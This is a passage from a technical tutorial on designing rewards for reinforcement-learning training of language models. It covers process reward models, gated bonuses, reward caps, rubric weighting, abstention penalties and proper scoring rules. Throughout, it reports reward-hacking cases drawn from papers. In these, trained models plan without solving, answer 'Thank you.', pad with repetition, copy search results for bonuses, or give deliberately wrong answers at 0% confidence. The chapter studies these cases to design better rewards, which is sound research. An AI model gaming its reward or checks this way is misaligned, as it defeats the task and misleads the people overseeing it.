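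The straight-line bonus also raised the share of attempts that ended in the lava during early training from 23% to 53%. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the theorem requires it to be 0 at every other ending too, including death in the lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. When the agent had a narrower view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path bonus got stuck in loops on the wall task and never learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, which failed, and the cause remains unknown.

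### Thinking without solving

Step scores for language models usually come from a process reward model, a neural network trained to judge each step of a solution. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built one from human judgements of mathematical steps and used it to train three versions of Qwen2.5. The standard method credits each solution step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. Training with this sum collapsed at its 25th step. By the 80th, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Adding a reward for right answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

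One training example shows how this happened. The solution had three steps that planned the work and six that carried it out, some of them wrong. The process reward model gave the wrong steps negative scores. Summing the scores made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the model being trained learned to write plans and leave the problem unsolved. Planning steps, like the restatements in the table, carry little risk of error.

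Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst score, and later steps get no credit. In the nine-step example, this made all the steps less likely, especially the first wrong one. Using the minimum also keeps the total within the range of a single step's score, however long the solution is. The section on caps covers other ways to bound a score.

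In practice, PURE approximates the minimum with a sum that weights each score r in proportion to exp(−r/T). With PURE's setting of T = 0.1, this formula gives the honest solution in the table 0.65 instead of 0.6. Adding four restatements raises the score to 0.68, and adding forty raises it to 0.80. The approximation therefore keeps a little of the plain sum's incentive to pad, which a smaller T would reduce.

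The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, in percent.

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Right answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Minimum of step scores | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Minimum, plus right answers on a tenth of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Taking the minimum did about as well as rewarding right answers, and it reached the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks in about 30% of the training steps. The evidence for combining the two is weaker than the averages suggest. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined reward beat right answers alone by 5 points on average, but 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and right answers alone scored 60.0%. The figures also come from each run's best saved version, so they leave out what happened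 later. When step scores were the only reward, the model began exploiting them at training step 270, and its share of right answers fell sharply while its reward rose.

### Answers with one step or none

Cheng and colleagues describe two more exploits, both of which reduce the number of steps. In one, the model wrote its whole solution as a single step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. They blame the baseline, the average that training subtracts from the score. An early version subtracted the average score per step once for every step in the output. If that average is 0.2, a one-step output with a total of 0.6 keeps 0.4, while a four-step output with the same total gets −0.2. They replaced this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

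In the other exploit, which took over at step 270, the model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the answer empty. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows. A polite phrase contains no mistake, so it gets a high score. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the design of the process reward model and recommend adding some rewards for right answers.

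The minimum is not a cause in either explanation. This seems correct for the one-step exploit, because the faulty baseline favours fewer steps however the scores are combined, as long as the average is positive. It is less clear for the zero-step exploit, where the scoring error came from the process reward model but the minimum increased the exploit's advantage. Under a sum, "Thank you." gets one step's score, which a longer solution with mostly positive scores can beat, whereas under the minimum it beats every solution with at least one lower-scoring step. The experiments cannot separate the two causes, because the runs with a sum collapsed long before step 270. Requiring a final answer before any step score counts would remove the advantage in either case.

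Rewarding right answers also has weaknesses. In a run that combined both rewards and doubled the step scores, the model began producing long, highly repetitive answers that still passed the answer check at training step 361. By step 365, reward and accuracy had dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such answers zero reward, but this helped little because the model found kinds of repetition that their detector missed.

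### A floor for well-formed answers

A format reward can set a minimum score instead of being added to the rest of the reward. Jayadas and colleagues gave their small search agent 0.1 for a well-formed answer with no matching words, but an answer with an F1 of 0.5 still scored 0.5. The table shows the highest values each reward reached during training with one of their three random seeds.

| Reward | Highest training reward | Highest exact match in training |
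|---|---|---|
| F1 with the 0.1 floor | 0.358 | 20.5% |
| F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |

The floor led to the highest reward and the lowest share of exact matches, because it gave well-formed wrong answers some reward. Average rewards already differed at the first measurement: they were 0.113, 0.072 and 0.045, although all three models gave an exact match 4.5% to 4.8% of the time.

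This doesn't mean that the floor harmed the model, because exact match on the separate test questions averaged 30.7% with the floor and 30.5% without it at equal training length. With one seed, the share of valid answers was also higher with the floor, at 98.2% instead of 89.3%. Rewards from different formulas are not comparable, so a designer has to compare models on a measure that doesn't depend on the formula.

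The floor has a small flaw because it applies only when F1 is exactly zero. A 39-word answer that contains a one-word reference has an F1 of 0.05, so it scores less than a well-formed answer with no matching words. Scoring every well-formed answer as the larger of F1 and 0.1 fixes this.

Format bonuses also tend to lose influence during training, because the bonus cancels out of the advantages once every output in a group has the right format. Before that, a small bonus can determine the advantages in groups where every answer is wrong, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Bonuses for behaviour that keeps varying, such as the number of searches, can distort training for much longer.

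### Bonuses that compete with being right

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent with four billion parameters whose reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The main part was the answer's F1. Another rewarded grounding, the overlap between the answer and the passages the search returned. The other three were deductions for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

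Around step 500, the agent's exact match on held-out questions averaged 26.8%. By step 1,000, its training score had reached about 0.50, while exact match had fallen to 19.9%. The logs show about one search per question and a grounding score of around 88%, which suggest that the agent searched once and copied words from the results. Verma instead describes it as searching a lot to look thorough. Copying earns the grounding reward whether or not the words answer the question, and searching only once keeps the deductions low.

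Keeping the bonuses smaller than the reward for a right answer doesn't prevent this. If a right answer earns 1 but isn't guaranteed, a bonus of 0.3 adds as much to the expected score as a 30-percentage-point gain in accuracy. Verma's agent lost about 7 points of exact match, so a gain of roughly 0.07 in the other parts of the score could have offset the loss.

Verma's remedy was a gate that multiplies the other four parts by a number that depends on F1:

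reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (other parts)

Here σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.05 at an F1 of 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose the agent can either search carefully or copy from the first search result, and that each answer is either perfect or completely wrong.

| Approach | Chance of being right | Other parts | Expected reward, sum | Expected reward, gate |
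|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful search | 30% | −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Quick copying | 10% | +0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Quick copying scores higher under the sum, while careful search scores higher under the gate. Verma prefers a smooth gate to one that is either open or shut, partly to keep the reward differentiable. GRPO doesn't need a differentiable reward, because it uses only the reward's value and not its slope. The better reason is that a smooth gate still gives partly right answers different scores depending on how good the search behaviour was.

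Verma reports that the gate stopped the exploit. The original run with the sum collapsed at step 1,302 as its outputs became too long. Doubling the length limit only postponed the collapse to step 1,416, so Verma blamed the sum. But a later run without the gate survived, though it performed worse than the gated one. The sum alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse, and the evidence favors the gate for performance rather than stability. A run on F1 alone collapsed at about step 600, with the agent making excessive tool calls, so removing the other parts didn't solve the problem.

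Standardizing each part by its own spread also did worse. It gives a repeated search as much influence as a wrong answer, but correctness should dominate.

### When the gate holds deductions

A gate withholds deductions as well as bonuses. Under Verma's formula, an agent whose answer is completely wrong isn't charged for extra searches or malformed commands. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, go further and count search behaviour only when F1 is exactly 1:

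reward = F1 + (search deduction, only if F1 = 1)

One experiment aimed to train an agent that searches only when it needs to. When the reward depended only on the answer, the agent was searching on nearly every question by step 50, and eventually about half its searches came after it had enough evidence. A fixed penalty for searching reduced the searches, but it also made avoiding search altogether the easier way to score. Accuracy fell, and training collapsed around step 250.

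SAAS sets the search penalty separately for each question by having the model attempt it with and without search. If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search is penalized. If only attempts with search succeed, SAAS penalizes only searches beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt. Otherwise, no searches are penalized. With a 3B model, SAAS reached an average accuracy of 45.8% with 1.13 searches per question, while the most accurate rival reached 43.6% with 1.89. With a 7B model, SAAS was slightly less accurate than that rival (48.7% versus 49.8%) but used fewer than half as many searches.

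This result also depended on when the search deduction began. Tang and colleagues first trained the agent on F1 only and added the deduction when its performance stopped improving. When they applied the deduction from the start, with the gate still in place, accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%. Their comparisons don't include a version without the gate, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

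The formula may also be exploitable, because it deducts for searches only when the answer is perfect. Suppose the deduction is 0.1 per search and the agent makes three searches on a question it could have answered without any. A perfect answer scores 0.7. If the reference has two words and the agent adds an unnecessary third, F1 is 0.8 and nothing is deducted, so the worse answer scores higher. This would seldom matter for an agent that averages one search per question. A designer can prevent it by keeping the total deduction smaller than the gap in F1 between a perfect answer and the next-best one.

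### When nothing passes the gate

A gate gives no guidance until some outputs pass it. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a group of 16 contains no right answer 85% of the time. In those groups a strict gate removes every other part of the reward, and if the gated parts are all there is, the advantages are zero. At a success rate of 10%, this happens in 19% of groups. A smooth gate helps only if the model gets partial credit often enough to open it. (Rubrics use a related device, the veto, which cancels the score when one criterion fails.)

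Verma suggests training the model on good examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions. For long tasks such as filling in forms on websites, Verma also recommends leaving valid commands, safety and avoiding endless repetition outside the gate, so that they count even when the task fails. A model that cannot issue a valid command will never succeed. Saving time or steps should count only after success or confirmed progress, since otherwise the quickest way to earn that credit is to stop early.

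Rewards for intermediate progress are the hardest part to place. They help most before the model can finish the task, but an agent rewarded for each click on a form field learns to keep clicking. Verma's rule is to reward the state of the form, such as whether a field contains the right value, instead of the action. This can still fail in the same way as the bicycle example if the agent gets a point for filling a field and loses nothing for clearing it. Using the number of correctly filled fields as the potential, and its discounted difference as the reward, removes the gain from filling and clearing the same field.

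## Setting caps and handling saturation

When a reward adds up scores for several qualities, a high score on one can offset a low score on another. A cap limits how much each quality can add to the reward, so a model that has reached the cap on one quality can raise its reward only by improving another. Caps also cause saturation: once several answers have reached the cap on a quality, the reward no longer distinguishes the good ones from the better ones on that quality.

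### Trading one quality for another

Suppose a program scores answers for helpfulness and safety, with 0 for an ordinary answer and no upper limit. The table shows the sum of the two scores when each is left unchanged, capped at 3, passed through the S-shaped function σ from the previous section, or passed through σ and then a logarithm.

| Helpfulness, safety | Plain sum | Hard cap at 3 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
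|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, −2 | 7 | 1 | 1.12 | −2.13 |
| 3, 3 | 6 | 6 | 1.91 | −0.10 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.39 |

The plain sum ranks the lopsided answer first, while the other three rules rank the balanced answer first because they give a 9 little or no more credit than a 3.

These caps treat low scores differently. The sigmoid levels off at the bottom as well as the top, so a fall in safety from −2 to −10 lowers its output by only 0.12, and a model loses little by giving up on a quality it does badly. The lopsided answer still beats the ordinary one under both the sigmoid and the hard cap. It loses under the log-sigmoid, where each further point of failure lowers the result by nearly a full point. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower limit, so one terrible score can outweigh everything else (the logarithmic score in the section on confidence has the same property).

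### A reward for being good in every respect

The log-sigmoid has a natural meaning when the scores come from a reward model trained on human preferences. Such models usually turn the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that people prefer one to the other:

probability that A beats B = σ(score of A − score of B)

The scores themselves are unbounded, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. An answer that beats a reference answer 99% of the time scores 4.6 points above it, and one that beats it 99.9% of the time scores 6.9 points above it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that people would hardly notice this difference if the reference was already good. Yet training on raw scores can multiply the better answer's relative probability by ten. They proposed this reward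 instead:

reward = log σ(score − reference score)

This is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference. With the same training settings, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% now multiplies the relative probability by only 1.01. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if people judge two qualities independently, the sum of the two scores is the logarithm of the chance that an answer beats the reference on both. In the table, that chance is 91% for the balanced answer and 12% for the lopsided one.

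Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the reward on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using PPO and separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When they trained for each quality separately, the transformed reward gave better win rates than the raw score at every amount of drift, according to two evaluators. It also made the model less likely to format answers as lists or tell people to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, both of which the reward models scored highly.

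For both qualities together, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores. It did so even without training, when the researchers drew up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest score. That test left little room for exploits, so the gain probably came from requiring both qualities at once.

The reference score decides where the reward levels off. For helpfulness alone, the researchers set it at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on each prompt. A reference that is too low makes the reward saturate while the answers are still poor, and one that is too high keeps the reward almost a straight line, so the transform has almost no effect. A fixed reference of zero for every prompt did worse than the raw score. When a designer combines qualities, the references also act as weights, because a quality with a low reference saturates early and more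 of the training then goes toward the others.

### Rewards that rise fast and then level off

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should be bounded at both ends, rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. They use the sigmoid σ(score − reference score), where the reference is the starting model's answer. The curve is steepest at the start of training, when the model's answers are about as good as the reference, and flattens where reward models are least reliable. In their runs, the sigmoid tracked an independent judge's win rates up to about 0.8 and less closely above that.

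They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, several times, each time with a different treatment of the same kind of reward. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained model with the starting model. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Reward in training | Win rate (%) | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 50.0 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 |
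| Hard clipping around the running mean | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 | 1,207 |

The zero for hard clipping is weaker evidence against hard caps than it appears, because the clipping limits moved. They were set one standard deviation either side of the running mean, so they presumably rose with the scores and never stopped the increase. In a separate test with a fixed ceiling on the raw score, lowering the ceiling reduced the exploitation.

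The log-sigmoid did slightly worse than no training, in contrast to the PaLM 2 results. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards are hard for PPO to predict, which makes its updates unstable. The log-sigmoid still allows large negative rewards, which may partly explain its poor result.

The sigmoid's main benefit is preventing collapse. It made little difference to a run's best checkpoint, and it helped less with GRPO, which has no learned value function to destabilize. Under GRPO, Llama 3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score but ended near 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with the raw score, at 84% versus 81% with the sigmoid.

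GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards is probably another reason. Suppose half the answers in a group score 3 points above the reference and half score 6. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between them from 3 to 0.045, but after the division the advantages are +1 and −1, just as they would be without the sigmoid. A smooth cap therefore can't weaken the push toward the higher-scoring answers in such a group, whereas a hard cap at 3 removes it by making all the rewards equal.

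### When every answer reaches the cap

When all the answers in a group reach the cap, their scores differ only in minor terms such as length or format. GRPO then scales those differences up to full strength, however small they are, as explained in the section on what to divide by.

When two answers both reach the cap, a length penalty favors the shorter one, which is the right choice if they are equally good. But if the cap is so low that answers that reach it still differ in quality, the model will cut useful material because it no longer raises the score.

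Each prompt saturates separately, and rather suddenly. If a prompt gets eight answers and each has a 50% chance of full marks, all eight get full marks 0.4% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, all eight do 43% of the time. An average score can therefore hide many prompts from which the model no longer learns anything. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run in which the average score on held-out prompts rose only from 0.756 to 0.795, while the number of answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30 out of 81.

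One way to handle saturation is to drop the saturated prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) score the model's answers before training and again between stages, and keep only the prompts with mid-range scores. Prompts with very high scores leave the model little to learn, and very low scores may come from faulty data.

### A mention counts as much as an explanation

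Every line of a rubric has a built-in cap. A yes/no criterion such as "mentions the side effects" gives full credit for the first passing mention. Repetition therefore adds nothing to the score, which is an advantage over uncapped word counts, but neither does a good explanation. If a rubric lists four points, an answer that names all four in one sentence scores 4, while an answer that properly explains three of them scores 3.

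Grading each point as absent (0), mentioned (0.5) or explained (1) reverses the order, to 2 and 3. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe such levels as a middle ground between yes/no checklists, which are easy to add up but coarse, and written critiques, which are hard to turn into a number. Levels postpone saturation without removing it, and the judge must be able to tell them apart. (The section on rubrics covers what models trained on criteria of this kind learn to write.)

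A cap on each criterion also doesn't stop easy criteria from making up for an essential one, a weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds in the standard formula:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights), clipped to between 0 and 1

An answer that misses an essential criterion worth 3 points can recover the loss by meeting three minor ones worth 1 point each. Clipping the score to between 0 and 1 doesn't prevent this, since the score can never exceed 1 anyway. Only the lower limit has any effect, and it creates another loophole. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and once these have cancelled all the points an answer earned, further faults don't lower its score.

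### Telling very good answers apart

The alternative to ignoring differences among the top outputs is to measure them better. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why these differences matter so much. In theory, training with a penalty for drift multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of outputs ends up with 63% of the probability and the bottom half with 0.7%. Scoring errors among the best outputs therefore affect the trained model far more than errors among the worst.

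Caps and finer measurement both address this problem. A cap discards differences that the scorer can't measure, which prevents harm but provides no training signal from them. Zhang and colleagues tried to make those differences measurable. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write a rubric of yes/no criteria for each prompt. It then compared two answers from stronger models to find what distinguished them, and revised the rubric. With larger pools of answers, it repeated this with the two highest-scoring answers each time. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging.

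They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each version of the rubrics. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model of the same size. Accuracy is how often the rubric gave the higher score to the answer GPT-4.1 preferred in a pair.

| Rubric | Win rate, general (%) | Win rate, health (%) | Win rate, finance (%) | Accuracy, strong answers (%) | Accuracy, weak answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
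| From the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| Plus one pair of good answers | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| Plus one pair of great answers | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Plus four pairs of great answers | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Plus four pairs from varied models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

Accuracy on strong answers is below 50% throughout, but ties count as errors, so this doesn't make the rubrics worse than a coin toss. Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties.

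GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so that differences in preference would not affect the comparison. Scores also rose on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria curated by experts, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. In longer runs, win rates began to fall later with the refined rubrics, but they still fell.

### Moving weight away from criteria already met

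A designer can also change how the criteria combine. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues use saturation functions, which give diminishing returns once a score in one dimension passes a threshold. They also stretch the differences between high scores. The two methods are compatible if the flattening applies to single dimensions and the stretching to the total. Their model scored 5.2 points higher on average across seven benchmarks than the model they started from. That gain reflects the whole recipe, including the choice of data and a rubric against known exploits, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the saturation functions.

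Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, provide a more direct comparison of ways to combine criteria. Their method estimates, for each group of answers, how fully the better answers meet each criterion, as a number P from 0 to 1. It then adjusts the weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − P)²

If two criteria start with equal weights and P is 0.9 for fluency and 0.4 for following a difficult instruction, the factors are 0.01 and 0.36. Fluency then has about 3% of the total weight. If fluency later gets worse, its P falls and its weight rises again.

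They compared this with fixed weights, a veto and the minimum score. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Way of combining criteria | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Fixed equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Fixed weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
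| Focal, from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal, from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The veto and the minimum did worst, though they most strictly prevent strength in one quality from offsetting weakness in another. They probably did worst because they discard most of the information in the other criteria. Focal weighting beat the best fixed weights by 1.4 to 2.5 points, and more than half of the largest gain came from one benchmark, Arena-Hard. The veto follows *Rubric Anchors*, but the comparison did not include that paper's saturation functions.

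Focal weighting risks giving more weight to a criterion that no answer can meet, or that the judge misreads, because the criterion appears to have plenty of room for improvement. If every answer fails a criterion, it can't distinguish between them, just as it couldn't if every answer passed. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead directs training towards criteria that the current model can learn from, and keeps the human-chosen weights for evaluation. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from educational testing. A network takes the prompt and each criterion, then predicts how hard the criterion is and how sharply it distinguishes better answers from worse ones.

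*Open Rubric System* (2026) compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, because individual scoring limits how finely a reward can distinguish them. A comparison can rank one answer above another even when both would get full marks. But it can also do this when the only remaining differences are trivial, and training will then reinforce those differences.

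## Scoring confidence and the choice not to answer

The usual reward for factual questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has an expected reward of 1/365.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods confidently. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could score it below an answer containing false claims.

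### A price for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability p expects p − c(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero when p > c/(1 + c). The same threshold applied to items in a list. Kalai and colleagues start from the other end and choose the confidence t above which the model should answer:

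penalty for a wrong answer = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. Giving t points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, because it only shifts and rescales the three scores.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold t in the instructions for each benchmark question, so that a model can adapt to it. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often declines to answer does best when the penalty is high, and one that rarely declines does best when it is low. Training could also use a reward with a different t for each prompt, stated in the prompt.

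### How exact match removes abstention

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, measured what happens without such a penalty. They took questions that depend on a particular Wikipedia passage and removed the passages containing the answers from the search index, so the right response was to abstain. With a prompt that allowed abstaining, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After training on exact match, it abstained on 3% to 14% across three runs, and the drop came within the first 100 steps. All the training questions had answers, so abstaining never earned a reward.

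The starting figure of 47% overstates how well the model recognized missing evidence, because the models in this experiment abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the passage was missing than when it was present. Training therefore mainly removed a general tendency to abstain, rather than an ability to recognize when evidence was missing.

The *EchoSpec* reward gives 1 point for a right answer if the agent has found the passage, and 1 for abstaining when there is no passage to find. Abstaining on an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, with λ = 0.1. If a question is certain to be answerable, answering is better than abstaining when the chance of earning the full point is above 0.1/1.1, or 9%. But an agent can seldom tell for certain. If it estimates a 30% chance that the evidence is missing, abstaining earns an expected 0.3 points, and answering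 is better only when the chance of earning the full point is above (0.3 + 0.1)/1.1, or 36%. Most of the incentive to abstain then comes from the credit for correct abstentions, which depends on how many unanswerable questions the training set contains.

The penalty still seems to help. The full method, which also includes a first stage of imitation, abstained on 37.6% of the unanswerable questions, averaged over three runs. A single run with λ = 0 abstained on 20.6%, and its precision on ordinary questions was 42.3%, compared with 47.1% for the full method. The full method still abstained on 27.8% of the questions whose passage was available.

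Yang and colleagues also had to drop GRPO's division by the spread of the group's rewards. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the division cancels λ, just as it cancels the size of a small bonus, so the designer loses control of the threshold. When the researchers kept the division, abstention on answerable questions rose to 61–79% within 50 steps.

### The guessing threshold in SimpleQA

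A benchmark can reward guessing even if it tracks abstentions. SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, has 4,326 short factual questions and marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among those attempted. For n questions, a attempts and c correct answers, this simplifies to

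F = 2c / (n + a)

One more attempt raises the F-score, F, if its chance of being right is above F/2, just as with F1 for lists. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the loophole and warn that a model scoring below 50% should guess whenever it is at least 50% sure, but the threshold is lower than that. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so it would have gained from any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right.

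They suggest a fixed penalty as an alternative without the loophole. The table applies penalties of 1 and 9 points to some of their results, per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | F-score | Total, penalty 1 | Total, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −390.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
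| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 9.2 | −13.6 | −168.0 |
| Never answering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, Claude 3 Sonnet does best of the four models because it left three-quarters of the questions unanswered. A model that never answered would score zero and beat all four. These results are defensible as a measurement because the models had not been told about a penalty, and a model that answered only when it was more than 90% likely to be right would score above zero.

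A penalty of 9 is riskier as a training reward. A model that starts out like these can immediately raise its score by declining to answer, but it then produces few answers that could teach it which questions it can handle. Starting with a small penalty and raising it as the model improves should reduce this risk.

### Rules that favor the true probability

An abstention shows only that the model's confidence was below some threshold. A stated probability is more useful, but it requires its own score.

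An obvious choice is a linear score, which gives the forecaster the probability it assigned to whatever happened. A forecast of 70% for rain earns 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't. Unfortunately, a forecaster who believes that the chance is 70% does better by reporting 100%. With a true probability p and a reported probability q, the expected score is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

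This rises steadily with q when p is above 50% and falls steadily when p is below 50%, so the best report is always 0 or 1.

A proper scoring rule is one under which no report has a higher expected score than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report scores lower. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example for weather forecasts in 1950, and I. J. Good described the logarithmic score in 1952. With y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it doesn't, and with signs chosen so that higher is better:

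Brier score = −(q − y)²

log score = ln q if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

The table shows the expected scores of four reports when the true probability is 70%.

| Report | Linear | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | −∞ |

The expected Brier score is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is highest when q equals p.

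For yes/no events, a representation that Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery discuss in their 2007 survey shows what smooth proper rules have in common. As the report q increases, the expected score changes at the rate

w(q) × (p − q)

where the weight w(q) is never negative. The score therefore rises until q reaches p and falls afterwards, whatever the weights are. The rules differ only in how strongly they correct an error in different parts of the scale. The Brier score has a weight of 2 everywhere. The log score's weight is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a report of 50% and about 100 at 1%, so it corrects overconfidence much more forcefully. Adding two proper rules gives another proper rule, and Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, train a model that chooses among listed options on the sum of these two.

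A proper rule also needs a suitable score for a missing forecast. Brier and log scores are never positive, so a program that scores unreadable outputs at the usual default of 0 gives them a perfect score. A small deduction still rewards some omissions. If a missing forecast scores −0.2 under the Brier rule, omitting the number beats an honest report on average whenever the true probability is between about 28% and 72%.

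### When the model also chooses the answer

A language model that states its confidence in its own answer also chooses that answer, whereas a weather forecaster can't choose the weather. If the reward is the Brier score alone, the model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, report 0% confidence and get a perfect score.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained to answer questions and continued training it on the Brier score alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

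Their own method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), adds the Brier score to a point for being right:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the model honestly reports its chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This always rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, which is never better than an honest attempt.

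With the log score in place of the Brier score, the expected reward is p minus the entropy of p, a measure of uncertainty:

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Chance of being right | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the log version, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores higher on average than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Among answers with less than a 27% chance of being right, even an honest model scores higher on average by giving a less likely one.

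### Why the confidence score must be bounded

The log version fails because the penalty for reporting low confidence in a correct answer can exceed the reward for getting it right. If a model reports 1% confidence in an answer that turns out to be correct, it earns 1 point for the answer but gets a log score of −4.6. The penalty grows without limit as the reported confidence approaches zero.

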